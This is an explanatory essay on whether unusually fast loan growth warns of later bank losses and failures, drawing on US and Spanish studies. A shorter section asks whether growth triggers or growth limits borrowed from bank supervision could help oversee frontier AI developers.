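# Rapid growth as a warning sign in banks, and whether it can serve as one for AI developers

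## Bank balance sheets, capital and warning signals

Banks that expand their lending unusually fast tend to suffer larger losses than other banks, usually some years later. Bank supervisors, who can order banks to change course, therefore have reason to examine fast-growing banks more closely. If a bank is already weak, US law generally forbids it to grow until regulators have accepted a plan to rebuild its capital. In 2026 several researchers, and the head of at least one large artificial intelligence (AI) company, proposed borrowing from bank regulation to oversee the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. The computing power these companies use and the capabilities of their models also grow fast, and the pace might give early warning of trouble. Whether rapid growth could serve as a warning sign for AI developers depends partly on how banks lose money and how soon outsiders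 can tell.

### One small bank

A bank borrows from depositors and lends to households and firms. Its loans are assets because borrowers have promised to repay them, and its deposits are liabilities, or debts, because the bank must pay them back. (CORE Econ's *The financial sector* sets out the same bookkeeping for a bank that stores and lends grain.) The bank's net worth, which OpenStax's *The Role of Banks* also calls bank capital, is its assets minus its debts. Because capital is this difference, rather than cash in a vault, it shrinks whenever the assets lose value and the debts stay the same.

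A bank with 100 of loans, 94 of deposits and no other assets or liabilities has capital of 6. Its capital ratio, which is capital divided by assets, is 6%. That is a realistic figure. US regulators require at least 5% on a similar measure, among other tests, before they call a bank well capitalized, according to *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a chapter in the enforcement manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits.

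Now some borrowers stop paying and the bank recovers nothing from them.

| | Loans | Deposits | Capital | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 94 | 6 | 6.0% |
| After a loss of 4 | 96 | 94 | 2 | 2.1% |
| After a loss of 7 | 93 | 94 | −1 | below zero |

After a loss of 4, the bank can still pay everyone, but a further loss of more than 2 would leave it unable to. After a loss of 7, it is insolvent, because it would be 1 short of what it owes even if every remaining borrower repaid in full. It might still stay open for a while, since depositors rarely all ask for their money on the same day.

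Growth also lowers a bank's capital ratio if the bank raises no new capital. In the example, suppose the bank takes in 50 more of deposits before any loans go bad, and lends all of it. It now has 150 of loans, 144 of deposits and the same 6 of capital, so its ratio has dropped to 4%. If 4% of its loans then fail, the loss is 6 and the capital is gone. Without the growth, the same share of bad loans would have left the bank with 2 of capital.

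Weak banks also face the danger of a run, in which many depositors withdraw at once and the bank has to sell long-term assets quickly, often at a loss that reduces its remaining capital. *Banks*, an explainer from the International Monetary Fund, lists a low ratio of capital to assets among the main sources of vulnerability, and notes that a run can hit a solvent bank too.

If panics struck sound banks at random, balance sheets could not warn of a failure. In *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) examined the balance sheets of about 37,000 US banks between 1863 and 2024, more than 5,000 of which failed. Runs were common in failures before federal deposit insurance, but they mostly hit banks whose condition had already worsened. By their estimate, runs on weak but solvent banks could explain less than 8% of failures in that era if closing a bank destroys none of its value, and 22%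 if closure destroys a fifth of it. Both assumptions are deliberately extreme. Even the higher figure implies that most failures had a cause that built up beforehand, which is the minimum any warning system needs.

### Why the losses come late

A new loan almost always looks healthy, because the borrower has just passed the bank's checks and often still has some of the money. A property developer, for instance, may pay the first two years of interest out of the loan itself during construction, so the trouble shows only when the finished offices stand empty. In a strong economy, a struggling borrower can also repay the bank by refinancing with another lender or selling the property. Weak loans become apparent when borrowers can no longer do either.

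Recording the loss takes more time. The borrower first falls behind, then the bank classes the loan as non-performing (seriously overdue, or unlikely to be repaid in full), and later it writes off what it cannot recover. US banks must set aside an allowance for expected losses, but they estimate it largely from past experience, which includes few defaults after several good years. Because a bank earns interest and fees from the start, its reported profits can be highest while it is making its worst loans.

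The long US record fits this account. Correia and colleagues found that non-performing loans rise and solvency erodes gradually over several years before a bank fails. They also found that failing banks typically go through a boom and then a bust in their assets in the decade before failure. As these banks approach failure, they rely more on noncore funding, which comes from costly, rate-sensitive sources such as time deposits (deposits fixed for a set term) and wholesale borrowing from other financial firms.

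A bank can become insolvent even if every borrower pays on time. When interest rates rise, its long-term bonds and fixed-rate loans lose value, and its funding may cost more as well. These losses can occur much faster than losses from bad loans.

### What supervisors see, and what they can do

Every quarter, each US bank files a Call Report, a standard set of accounts that includes its balance sheet, its income and the amount of its overdue loans. A supervisor can compute loan growth from two successive reports. Federal law calls for the accounting behind these filings to reflect a bank's capital accurately and to make supervision effective. Under the FDIC's rules, a Call Report that shows too little capital can itself count as notice to the bank that restrictions now apply.

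Supervisors examine banks on site as well as reading their published accounts. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes powers to read internal documents, interview employees at any level and require changes when a pattern looks worrying. Wills defines supervision as access to private information combined with discretion over how to act on it. Supervisors usually escalate in steps. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, describe these as a question, then a warning, then an order, and ultimately the power to freeze a product, block a dividend or make the bank raise capital.

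US law reduces regulators' discretion through prompt corrective action, which imposes increasingly strict measures on a bank, including limits on its growth, as its capital ratio falls below successive fixed levels. Its stated purpose, in the statute's text on govinfo, is to resolve banks' problems at the least long-term loss to the deposit insurance fund.

Warning signals do not guarantee that anyone acts in time. Switzerland's supervisor had voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, but it never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. That spring, US regulators closed three banks whose failures rank as the second, third and fourth largest in the country's history by nominal size. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, notes that people still disagree over whether banks should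 have faced stricter minimums for capital and liquidity (cash and assets that a bank can sell quickly). Correia and colleagues, who studied a longer record, conclude that both supervisors and depositors seem slow to react to what banks' accounts already show.

### Leading indicators, false alarms and AUC

A leading indicator moves before a harm occurs and a lagging indicator moves after it, so the label depends on which harm is meant. The capital ratio usually falls before a bank fails, which makes it a leading indicator of failure. But it lags bad lending, often by years, because it drops only once the bank has recorded the losses. Prompt corrective action is based on the capital ratio, so it also responds late to bad lending.

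Loan growth is an appealing warning sign because it shows up in the quarter in which it happens, but it can have several causes. A bank may be growing because it has lowered its lending standards, or because a rival has closed and left good customers looking for a lender.

Any rule that uses such a measure to flag banks will raise some false alarms, by flagging banks that go on to do fine, and miss some failures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 banks will fail within three years, and a supervisor flags the 100 fastest growing. If 12 of the 20 are among them, the supervisor has missed 8 failures and raised 88 false alarms. Flagging the 200 fastest growing might catch 16 of the 20 but raise 184 false alarms. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other, so reducing both requires a better measure.

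To compare measures without first choosing a cut-off, researchers usually use the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a measure puts a randomly chosen bank that failed at higher risk than a randomly chosen bank that survived. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The models of Correia and colleagues, which combine measures of solvency and funding with economic conditions, score between 0.90 and 0.95 on US banks since the introduction of deposit insurance.

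A rule with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms, because AUC does not depend on how rare failure is. In the invented example, the first rule flagged 60% of the failing banks and only 9% of the healthy ones, but 88 of its 100 alarms were false. The problem is milder in real data. Correia and colleagues looked at banks in the worst 5% on both insolvency risk and reliance on noncore funding. More than a quarter of these banks failed within three years, 10 to 25 times the average rate. That is a very strong signal by the standards of the field, but well over half of the banks it flags could still be open three years later.

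The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. An extra examination of a sound bank wastes some staff time, but an order to stop lending deprives the bank of business and its customers of credit.

### From banks to AI developers

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper, used "frontier" for models that might have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, and warned that such capabilities can arise unexpectedly. Officials who oversee these companies know less than the companies do and cannot be sure which dangers are real. Wills argues that bank-style supervision suits that position, because government can gather information first and hold back rigid rules until it has learned more. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used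 the comparison more narrowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he promised outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has and cited supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcomed the step but objected that it leaves out what makes bank supervision work, which is pay that does not come from the supervised company, known steps for escalation and the power to stop things. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a proposal by Google DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, for a standards body that would copy the one overseeing US stockbrokers. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds finance a more illuminating comparison than nuclear power, although nuclear accidents look more like the feared AI catastrophes.

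Some of these proposals concern speed in particular. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes what amounts to a growth trigger, a rule under which fast growth itself sets off a response. Faster growth in capability would automatically bring stronger safeguards, such as more independent audits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a growth limit, which slows or stops the growth itself. Amodei calls for legislation that includes speed limits, to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of building their successors.

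Treating fast growth as a warning sign is different from limiting growth as a remedy. A supervisor who trusts growth as a signal may still prefer to inspect the bank or require more capital. And it can make sense to stop a weak bank from growing even if growth did not contribute to its weakness. We therefore need to answer two questions, first for banks and then for AI developers. Does unusually fast growth reliably warn of later harm, early enough to be useful and without too many false alarms? And when a warning does come, is limiting growth a good first remedy?

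## Fast lending and the losses that follow

Lending rises in good times and defaults rise in recessions, so fast loan growth comes before heavy losses in almost every business cycle, and would do so even if the two were unrelated. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas raised this objection to assuming that the growth causes the losses. To answer it, researchers have to show that fast-growing banks do worse than slow-growing banks in the same economy.

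Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2018), in *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?*, made that comparison for the United States. They followed 664 listed banks with more than $2 billion of assets (in 2013 dollars) from 1972 to 2014. Each year they ranked the banks by loan growth over the previous three years and split them into quarters. The typical bank in the fastest quarter outgrew the typical bank in the slowest by about 10 percentage points a year in the late 1970s and by 33 points in the late 1990s. They then tracked the banks' shares for up to three more years.

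Shares in the quarter of banks whose lending grew fastest returned 7.4 percentage points a year less than shares in the quarter whose lending grew slowest. Part of that gap could have nothing to do with lending, since small companies, cheaply priced companies and companies whose shares have recently done well tend to earn unusual returns. So Fahlenbrach and colleagues took each bank's return and subtracted the return on shares of similar size, price relative to book value and recent performance. The gap was still more than 12 percentage points over the three years.

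The gap in returns means that the fast growers' loans turned out worse than investors had expected. If investors had known that the loans were riskier, they would have paid less for the shares at the start, and the later losses would not have hurt returns.

The pattern held when Fahlenbrach and colleagues left out every period that touched a recession, with the fast growers still lagging by 4.8 points a year over three years. When they ranked banks only against others in the same part of the country, the gap was 5.6 points. Of 596 banks, 256 spent time in both the fastest and the slowest quarter of banks by growth, and a bank's shares did considerably worse after its own fast periods than after its own slow ones. That counts against the idea that the poor returns come from banks that are always reckless and happen to grow fast.

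Growth over three years predicted returns well, but growth over a single year did little to predict them.

Still, the finding holds only on average. Growth in total assets alone explained less than 1% of the variation in returns, so many fast growers did fine. The difference between fast and slow growers was clearer in the risk of a share-price collapse. Fahlenbrach and colleagues defined a collapse as a return in the worst 5% of the sample, which over three years meant losing more than 30% a year. Banks in the fastest-growing quarter were 4.6 to 5.8 percentage points more likely than those in the slowest to suffer a collapse over two or three years, though no more likely over one year. Few of these banks failed (only 22 left the stock market through bankruptcy or liquidation), so these results are about losses and don't settle whether growth predicts failure.

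### Profits first, losses later

The banks' accounts show where the disappointment came from. A bank's return on assets is its yearly profit divided by its assets. Its loss provision is the amount it sets aside in a year for bad loans, which is deducted from that year's profit.

| Fastest quarter compared with slowest | In the year of the ranking | Three years later | Average for all banks |
|---|---|---|---|
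| Return on assets | 0.21 points higher | 0.16 points lower | 0.77% |
| Loss provisions as a share of loans | 0.38 points lower | 0.17 points higher | 0.68% |

After three years of rapid growth, the fast growers look like some of the best-run banks in the country. They earn more than the slow growers and set aside less for loan losses. Their profit advantage starts to shrink the following year, and by the third year after the growth period they do worse than the slow growers on both measures.

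Some of this swing may come from the slow-growing banks. Banks with heavy losses usually cut back their lending, so the slowest quarter probably includes banks that were about to recover from a bad spell. Their recovery could close the gap between the two groups, but it could not by itself make the fast growers do worse than the slow ones.

Stock analysts were too optimistic about the fast growers, though not enormously so. They expected the fast growers' earnings to rise 1.9 percentage points a year faster than the slow growers' over the next five years. Three years later, when the fast growers' shares were already well behind, analysts still expected a difference of 1.2 points. Fahlenbrach and colleagues calculated that analysts overestimated the fast growers' earnings, relative to the slow growers', by 1.6% of current earnings one year ahead, 4.7% two years ahead and 6.0% three years ahead.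 The three-year figure is based on far fewer forecasts than the others.

### Growth without the bad loans

Banks that grew most through mergers also had disappointing share returns, 3.7 percentage points a year below those of banks that had made no acquisitions. But their accounts did not show the same fall in profits and rise in provisions, changes that came mainly from loans the fast-growing banks had made themselves. Shareholders can lose from a merger for other reasons, such as managers overestimating their ability to run the acquired bank. A plausible reason for the difference in the accounts is that purchased loans have usually been outstanding for a while, so some of the bad ones will have come to light before the sale, though Fahlenbrach and colleagues did not test this.

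Similarly, *Loan growth and loan quality* (Clair, 1992) found that well-capitalized Texas banks grew very rapidly without a decline in loan quality, for example by buying failed banks with help from the FDIC.

Growth in assets other than loans made no difference to later returns. These assets include cash, securities and a bank's sidelines outside traditional lending. Growth in total assets did predict poor returns, but only because total assets include loans, as Fahlenbrach and colleagues showed by separating the two. A supervisor looking for bad lending should therefore watch the loan book and not the whole balance sheet. (Securities can still ruin a bank through a rise in interest rates, as at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.)

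A third, less discussed gap in the pattern concerns small banks. When Fahlenbrach and colleagues ran the same test only on banks with less than $2 billion of assets, loan growth did not predict returns in the same way. Their data on most of these banks began in 1993. Still, most US banks are small, and the share-price evidence gives no good reason to flag them for growing.

### Spain and other countries

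Other evidence depends less on the stock market. In *Loan growth and riskiness of banks*, Foos, Norden and Weber (2010) studied more than 16,000 banks in 16 major countries between 1997 and 2007. They measured abnormal loan growth, which is how much faster a bank's lending grew than lending in its country as a whole. Banks with high abnormal growth had to increase their loss provisions over the next three years. They also earned less interest relative to their lending, and their capital ratios fell.

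The fast-growing banks therefore had less capital to absorb their higher losses. The data end in 2007, before most of the losses of the global financial crisis.

Spain has unusually detailed lending records because its central bank registers every loan above €6,000. Jiménez and Saurina (2006), in *Credit Cycles, Credit Risk, and Prudential Regulation*, used this register to follow commercial and savings banks from 1984 to 2002, a period with two full lending cycles. They found that fast loan growth at a bank led to a higher share of non-performing loans four years later, with no reliable effect after two or three years. Growth above a bank's own average, or above the average of all banks, raised later problem loans, but growth below the average did not reduce them.

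Jiménez and Saurina then examined individual loans, using about 1.8 million observations of new lending to businesses. A loan was more likely to default three or four years later if the bank had made it while growing faster than usual. This held after they accounted for the loan's size, term and collateral (assets the bank can seize if the borrower does not pay), and for the borrower's region and industry. A shift into a riskier industry such as construction therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

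The effects were small, however. In the long run, one extra percentage point of loan growth raised a bank's problem-loan ratio by 0.7% of its level, which takes the average ratio from 3.94% to about 3.97%. By simple scaling, 20 extra points would take it to roughly 4.5%. By comparison, one extra point of growth in the Spanish economy lowered the ratio from 3.94% to 2.75%. On these numbers, a supervisor forecasting bad loans would learn more from the state of the economy than from a bank's growth rate.

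Jiménez and Saurina dropped the fastest-growing 5% of observations and the slowest-growing 5% to stop a few odd cases from distorting the results. That is sensible for describing an ordinary bank, but it also removes the banks that a growth alarm would flag first. If the damage from growth rises steeply at the extreme, their estimates would miss it.

The lags in these studies are closer than they look, because the studies measure from different points. Fahlenbrach and colleagues counted from the end of a three-year run of growth, when the earliest loans of the run were already about three years old. Jiménez and Saurina counted from the year of lending. The trouble that appears one to three years after a three-year run could easily be the same trouble that appears four years after a single year of fast lending.

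### Why a growing loan book looks healthy

Part of the delay is arithmetic. If a bank has 100 loans of equal size and 2 have gone bad, its bad-loan rate is 2%. If it then makes 30 more loans of the same size, none of which has had time to go bad, it has 2 bad loans in 130. The rate drops to about 1.5%, although no borrower has become any safer.

As long as a bank keeps growing fast, its bad-loan rate understates how often its loans fail. Suppose that the bad loans on a bank's books at any date are a fixed share of all the loans it had two years earlier. A bank that isn't growing and whose share is 2% reports a bad-loan rate of 2%. A rival whose share is 3%, but whose loan book grows by 30% a year, reports a lower rate, just under 1.8%, because its book is now 69% larger than the one that produced the bad loans. If the rival then stops growing, its reported rate rises to 3% within two years,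 even though its lending has been equally bad throughout.

An outsider can correct for this by dividing today's bad loans by the loan book of two years ago, which gives 3% at once. But no adjustment to the ratio can reveal problems in loans that are still too new to have gone bad.

Keeton (1999), in *Does Faster Loan Growth Lead to Higher Loan Losses?*, found the same pattern in state totals for US business loans from 1982 to 1996, after controlling for local earnings growth. He measured the delinquency rate, the share of loans at least 90 days overdue or no longer counted as earning interest. After an unexpected 1% rise in a state's lending, the delinquency rate fell to 1% below its starting level. It began to climb sharply after a year, returned to its starting level after two, and peaked after about five years at 1.8% above it. Keeton built the initial drop into his calculation because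 a loan cannot be overdue in the quarter in which the bank makes it, but he estimated the later rise from the data.

Those are percentages of the rate itself, so they sound smaller than they are. For the example bank, whose lending jumped 30%, they would mean the bad-loan rate falls from 2% to 1.5% and then peaks a little above 3%. This calculation stretches Keeton's estimates, which describe small changes at the state level, to a much larger change at a single bank, but it gives an idea of how misleading the early figures could be. A supervisor who waits for the bad-loan rate to confirm a suspicion about fast growth may first see the rate fall, and then wait two years for it to return to where it began.

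### Growth from looser lending and growth from demand

More broadly, Keeton asked whether loan growth should predict losses at all. He answered that it depends on why lending grew, and he distinguished three cases.

In the first, banks become more eager to lend. To attract more borrowers, they lower their interest rates and their standards, by asking for less collateral, accepting weaker credit histories or demanding less proof that the borrower will have the cash to repay. They lend to people and firms they would once have turned away, and more borrowers default.

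Demand can also rise for reasons that have nothing to do with borrowers' ability to repay. If selling bonds becomes expensive, for instance, companies that used to raise money that way will turn to banks instead. The banks then have more applicants, so they charge more and tighten their standards. Lending still grows, but the average borrower is safer and later losses should fall.

Finally, borrowers' own prospects may improve, perhaps because of new technology or cheaper oil. These borrowers want more credit and are more likely to repay, so banks might relax their standards without taking larger losses.

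| Why lending grew | Credit standards | Later losses |
|---|---|---|
| Banks became more willing to lend | Fall, before lending rises | Rise |
| Borrowers wanted more bank credit | Rise, after lending rises | Fall |
| Borrowers' projects improved | Could rise or fall | Probably fall |

The order of events can help show whether lending grew because banks became more willing to lend or because borrowers wanted more loans. Keeton used a Federal Reserve survey that asks senior loan officers at about 60 large banks whether they have recently tightened or eased their standards. In the 1990s lending sped up after banks eased, which is what we would expect if banks' willingness to lend drove the growth, although better prospects for borrowers could produce the same pattern. The evidence from 1967 to 1983 is more mixed. Easier standards led to faster lending then too, but fast lending also led banks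 to tighten, which suggests that much of the growth came from demand. In the autumn of 1998 banks tightened abruptly during a crisis in world capital markets, yet their lending stayed strong, which most observers attributed to companies turning from the bond market to banks.

Keeton concluded that looser lending explains much of the variation in loan growth, but that the link from growth to losses is "far from airtight". A supervisory rule based on raw growth will therefore flag some banks that grew only because they attracted more good customers. Growth deserves more suspicion when loan rates are falling and terms are loosening.

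The division between good and bad growth depends on the model. Keeton cites work by John Weinberg in which better prospects for borrowers lead to more losses, because banks relax their standards while borrowers are no more able to pay when things go wrong. In a model by Giovanni Dell'Ariccia and Robert Marquez, strong demand makes it less worthwhile for banks to screen applicants, so standards fall, whereas in Keeton's model they would rise. Growth from demand is probably safer on average, but it can still lead to losses.

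A surge in demand across a region should make most of its banks grow, so it is a poor explanation for one bank outgrowing its neighbours. When Fahlenbrach and colleagues ranked banks within regions, the gap shrank from 7.4 points a year to 5.6, so regional demand can explain at most about a quarter of it. Demand may still surge at a single bank, for instance if a competitor closes.

### What leads banks to make the bad loans

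A bank can sell more loans by charging too little for the risk. Suppose a borrower has a 5% chance of defaulting, and the bank would recover nothing if that happened. To break even, the bank must charge this borrower a little over 5 percentage points more than a perfectly safe one. If it charges only 2 points more, it will undercut every competitor that has priced the risk correctly, but it will lose about 3% of what it lends, on average. Until the defaults start, it collects the extra 2 points. This fits the accounts of the fast-growing banks, whose profits were high at first and fell later.

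A bank could instead grow by charging ordinary, safe customers less for loans. Fahlenbrach and colleagues ruled this out as the main explanation, because such a bank's profits would have dropped immediately. Foos and colleagues found that fast growers had lower relative interest income, which also suggests that these banks are not paid for the risks they take.

Even a careful bank can misprice its loans. A bank that tries to grow in an established market has to find new borrowers, and many of those available have already been rejected by other banks. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 will default. The first bank they visit has a check that catches 70% of the bad applicants and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. It approves 810 good borrowers and 30 bad ones, so 3.6% of its loans fail. That leaves 90 good and 70 bad applicants looking for another lender. A second bank applies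 its own, equally accurate check to them. It approves 81 good borrowers and 21 bad ones, so more than 20% of its loans fail. The second bank has not lowered its standards, but it wrongly assumes that its applicants are as likely to repay as those at other banks.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues favour optimism as the explanation. They draw on a theory by Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, in which people give too much weight to outcomes that recent news has made more likely. First, something really does improve, such as default rates or the local economy. Bankers and investors then expect the improvement to continue for too long, and they lend and buy shares beyond what it justifies. They correct themselves when the defaults arrive. The theory would explain why the same banks grow fast in some years and slowly in others, and why analysts make the same kind of error as bankers.

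Others blame incentives. If executives set targets for the volume of lending, a loan officer can meet them by taking risks that do not show up on the forms, and may have changed jobs by the time the loan fails. Executives also have reasons to favor growth, since new loans bring in fees now and losses later, and the head of a larger bank usually has more pay and standing. Jiménez and Saurina point out that a four-year lag gives managers and short-term shareholders a reason to push for growth and leave the losses to depositors and the deposit guarantee fund. They also describe Raghuram Rajan's argument about herding, which is that the market judges managers less harshly for a bad loan if every bank has made the same one, while managers who hold back as competitors grow may lose their jobs.

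Competition strengthens the temptation because it narrows the margin on each loan, so banks have to lend more to protect their profits. But it does not always weaken standards. The Dallas Fed economists cited surveys in which bankers said competition had lowered the price of loans but not the standards for granting them.

Banks may also lend faster as they forget past losses. Allen Berger and Gregory Udell proposed that a bank gradually loses the skills it acquired in its last bout of heavy losses. The loan officers who lived through it retire, their replacements have seen only good years, and those who stay begin to forget. Berger and Udell studied US commercial loans between 1980 and 2000 and found that a bank's lending grew faster as more time passed since its last bust. This is good evidence that growth picks up as losses recede, but forgetting is only one possible cause. A bank that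 has had several quiet years will also have rebuilt its capital, which lets it lend more.

The last explanation is that a bank's lending can grow faster than its ability to check the loans. A bank can double its lending in a year by hiring salespeople and opening offices, but it takes longer to double the number of people who know what a failing property project looks like. If its reviewers can examine 200 new loans a year in depth, they see half of the loans when the bank makes 400 and a quarter when it makes 800. New recruits also handle a larger share of the lending. Banks' financial statements do not record how many reviewers a bank has or how experienced they are, so there is much less evidence for this explanation than for the others. The closest support is Berger and Udell's point about inexperienced loan officers.

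### What the low provisions can settle

Fast-growing banks set aside less for loan losses than other banks, whereas a bank that knowingly made riskier loans and accounted for them honestly would set aside more from the start. Fahlenbrach and colleagues take this as a sign that the banks did not believe their loans were riskier. The low provisions support every explanation in which a bank misjudges its own risk, whether because of optimism, fading memory, stretched controls, or not realizing that it is lending to other banks' rejects. They are not evidence for one of these explanations over another, because the bank would set aside too little in every case.

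Dishonesty could also explain the low provisions. If loan officers hide the risk from their superiors, the superiors will set aside too little in good faith. If the superiors know about the risk but want to look profitable for another year or two, they could set aside too little on purpose. In the March 2016 first draft of their paper, Fahlenbrach and colleagues wrote that they could not completely distinguish optimism from these two possibilities. By September they leaned towards optimism. They argued that auditors, boards, investors and regulators would hardly have let a known incentive problem run for more than forty years, and that the pattern persisted through large changes in how banks pay their executives. They added that today's executives were once junior bankers, so to be fooled by their loan officers they would have to have forgotten any tricks they played themselves.

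These arguments rest on plausibility. Well-known incentive problems do persist in many industries, and the authors themselves call for data on ownership and pay to test the question properly.

The provisions are also weaker evidence of what bankers believed than they first appear. Under the US accounting rules that applied for most of the period, banks provided for losses that had probably already occurred, not for all the losses they expected. A banker who doubted the new loans could therefore have correctly reported low provisions. Dilution also makes provisions look low, because they are measured against a loan book enlarged by new loans. At 25% growth a year, a two-year delay between lending and losses cuts a bank's apparent loss rate by about a third.

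Neither problem affects the analysts' forecasts, so they are a more reliable sign of misplaced confidence. But analysts see less than a bank's own managers do, so the managers may not have been fooled even though the analysts were.

For an early warning, it may not matter much which explanation is right. An optimistic banker and a dishonest one will both tell a supervisor that the new loans are sound. The growth of the loan book is useful in either case because the supervisor can measure it without relying on the bank's opinion of its loans.

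## How well growth predicts bank failure

Heavier losses at fast-growing banks do not necessarily lead to more failures, since a bank can absorb losses and survive. Failures are rare, so testing whether growth predicts them requires a very large sample.

*Failing Banks*, which Correia and colleagues published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2026, combines the balance sheets of national banks (those with a federal charter) from 1863 to 1941 with those of all US commercial banks from 1959 to 2024. The data include 2,887 failures before 1935 and 2,233 after 1959. The study counts a bank as failed only if the authorities closed it, which excludes banks that the government rescued while they were still open. It also leaves out savings and loan associations, where failures in the 1980s were most common.

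### Boom and bust before a failure

Correia and colleagues traced each failing bank through its last ten years. Adjusted for inflation, the banks' assets rose by 34% on average from ten years to three years before failure, then shrank over the last two years. Loans drove the boom, while cash and securities grew more slowly. In the modern data, lending against real estate grew fastest, followed by lending to businesses, and consumer lending stayed flat. Banks that failed outside major crises went through a similar boom and bust.

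The 34% rise over seven years, a little more than 4% a year, combines two eras. In the older sample, the average bank did not grow at all after inflation. In the modern sample, the average bank grew by about 4% a year, but the boom at failing banks has also been considerably larger since 1959 than it was before 1935. *Why Do Banks Fail?* (2024), a series the three economists wrote for the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, describes failing banks as outgrowing their peers until about three years before they fail.

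Even so, an average across failed banks is of limited use to a supervisor, who needs to know what share of fast-growing banks go on to fail.

### One year ahead and five years ahead

Correia and colleagues sorted banks into fifths by the growth of their total assets over the previous three years. They estimated the chance that a bank in each fifth would fail within one, three and five years. The table gives their results for 1959 to 2024 as percentage-point differences from the middle fifth.

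| Asset growth over the previous three years | Fails within one year | Within three years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest fifth | +0.13 | +0.40 | +0.56 |
| Second fifth | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Middle fifth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth fifth | +0.04 | +0.10 | +0.22 |
| Fastest fifth | −0.07 | +0.24 | +0.80 |
| Average failure rate, all banks | 0.34% | 0.97% | 1.5% |

Over one year, the fastest-growing banks were no more likely to fail than banks with mid-range growth. Over three years their risk was 0.24 percentage points higher, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Over five years it was 0.80 points higher, which is a large difference when the average bank's risk is 1.5%. The five-year estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly 0.1 to 1.5 points.

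The slowest-growing fifth of banks had a raised risk of failure at every horizon. Over five years the fastest-growing banks did too, so the relation between growth and failure is roughly U-shaped. Over one year, only the slowest-growing banks had a clearly raised risk.

One reason is that the same bank can move from among the fastest growers to among the slowest. Imagine a bank whose assets are 100 eight years before it fails, 140 five years before and 150 four years before. They peak at 160, then fall to 130 one year before failure. Five years before failure, the bank has grown by 40% in three years, which would put it among the fastest growers in the modern sample. One year before failure, its assets are 13% lower than they were three years earlier, and it ranks among the slowest because the three-year window no longer includes the boom that ruined it.

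Other slow-growing banks never had a boom. Correia and colleagues suggest that low growth often signals a failing business, such as a bank that has been losing customers for years. Their estimates do not separate these banks from banks that once grew fast and have begun to shrink.

How well growth predicts failure depends heavily on how long before the failure growth is measured. A supervisor who looked only at the year before each failure would find many shrinking banks and few growing ones, and might conclude that growth is healthy.

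### Growth alone and growth alongside the accounts

The model behind the table also accounts for each bank's profits, reliance on noncore funding and age, and for recent economic growth and inflation. The 0.80-point difference is therefore between a fast-growing bank and an average-growing one with similar profits and funding. It measures how much growth adds to what a supervisor can learn from the rest of the accounts.

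In an appendix, Correia and colleagues also plot the unadjusted failure rate for each fifth. Here the fastest growers already have a higher risk of failure over three years, although the slowest growers are still the most likely to fail in the short run. One likely reason for the difference from the model's results is that fast growers often finance their growth with noncore funding, and the model counts that risk separately. Profits may have the opposite effect, since fast growers tend to be unusually profitable at first and high profits lower a bank's predicted risk.

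Funding matters more than growth. Suppose two similar banks each earn 1% of their assets a year, but the first draws 49% of its funding from noncore sources and the second draws 25%. (A quarter of the modern sample lies above 49% and a quarter below 25%.) The five-year estimates imply that the first bank's risk of failure is about 1.6 percentage points higher, twice the extra risk from being in the fastest-growing fifth. A supervisor who notices fast growth should therefore ask how the bank is funding it.

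The study may understate the danger of fast lending for two reasons. It measures total asset growth, but Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that only loan growth predicted poor returns. Its failure forecasts also exclude banks less than three years old, which often grow very quickly.

### Before 1935

In the older sample, fast growth adds almost nothing to the forecast. The fastest-growing fifth of banks were 0.08 percentage points less likely to fail than the middle fifth over one year and 0.09 points more likely over five years, a period in which the average bank had a 4.1% chance of failing. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Slow growth was a much stronger sign of trouble, adding 2.1 points to the risk of failure over five years.

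Correia and colleagues also fitted more detailed models to shorter periods. The fastest growers were 1.3 percentage points less likely to fail within five years than the middle fifth between 1914 and 1928, and 2.5 points less likely between 1929 and 1934. Supervisors who flagged fast-growing banks in those years would have picked out some of the safer ones.

The authors suggest several possible reasons for the change. For most of the earlier period, a national bank could have only one office, which limited how fast it could grow, and the law restricted its lending against real estate. Modern banks can raise money quickly from foreign wholesale markets and from brokered deposits, which a middleman gathers from many savers and places with banks that pay well. Deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue may also have encouraged banks to take more risk. If these explanations are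 right, growth became a warning sign only once banks could grow dangerously fast. The strength of the signal would then depend on the rules and markets of the time, and a growth trigger based on one period could fail in the next.

Some banks in the older period did fit the modern pattern. The Bank of the United States, a private bank despite its name, collapsed in December 1930 in what was then the country's largest bank failure. The economist Milton Friedman later called it a "perfectly good bank" that a run had brought down. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) describes how other scholars challenged that view. The bank had expanded rapidly in the 1920s and had unusually large real estate loans in a falling market. It also lent to insiders and used fraud to hide its weakness. Examiners had known of these problems well before it failed.

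### The failures of 2008 to 2010

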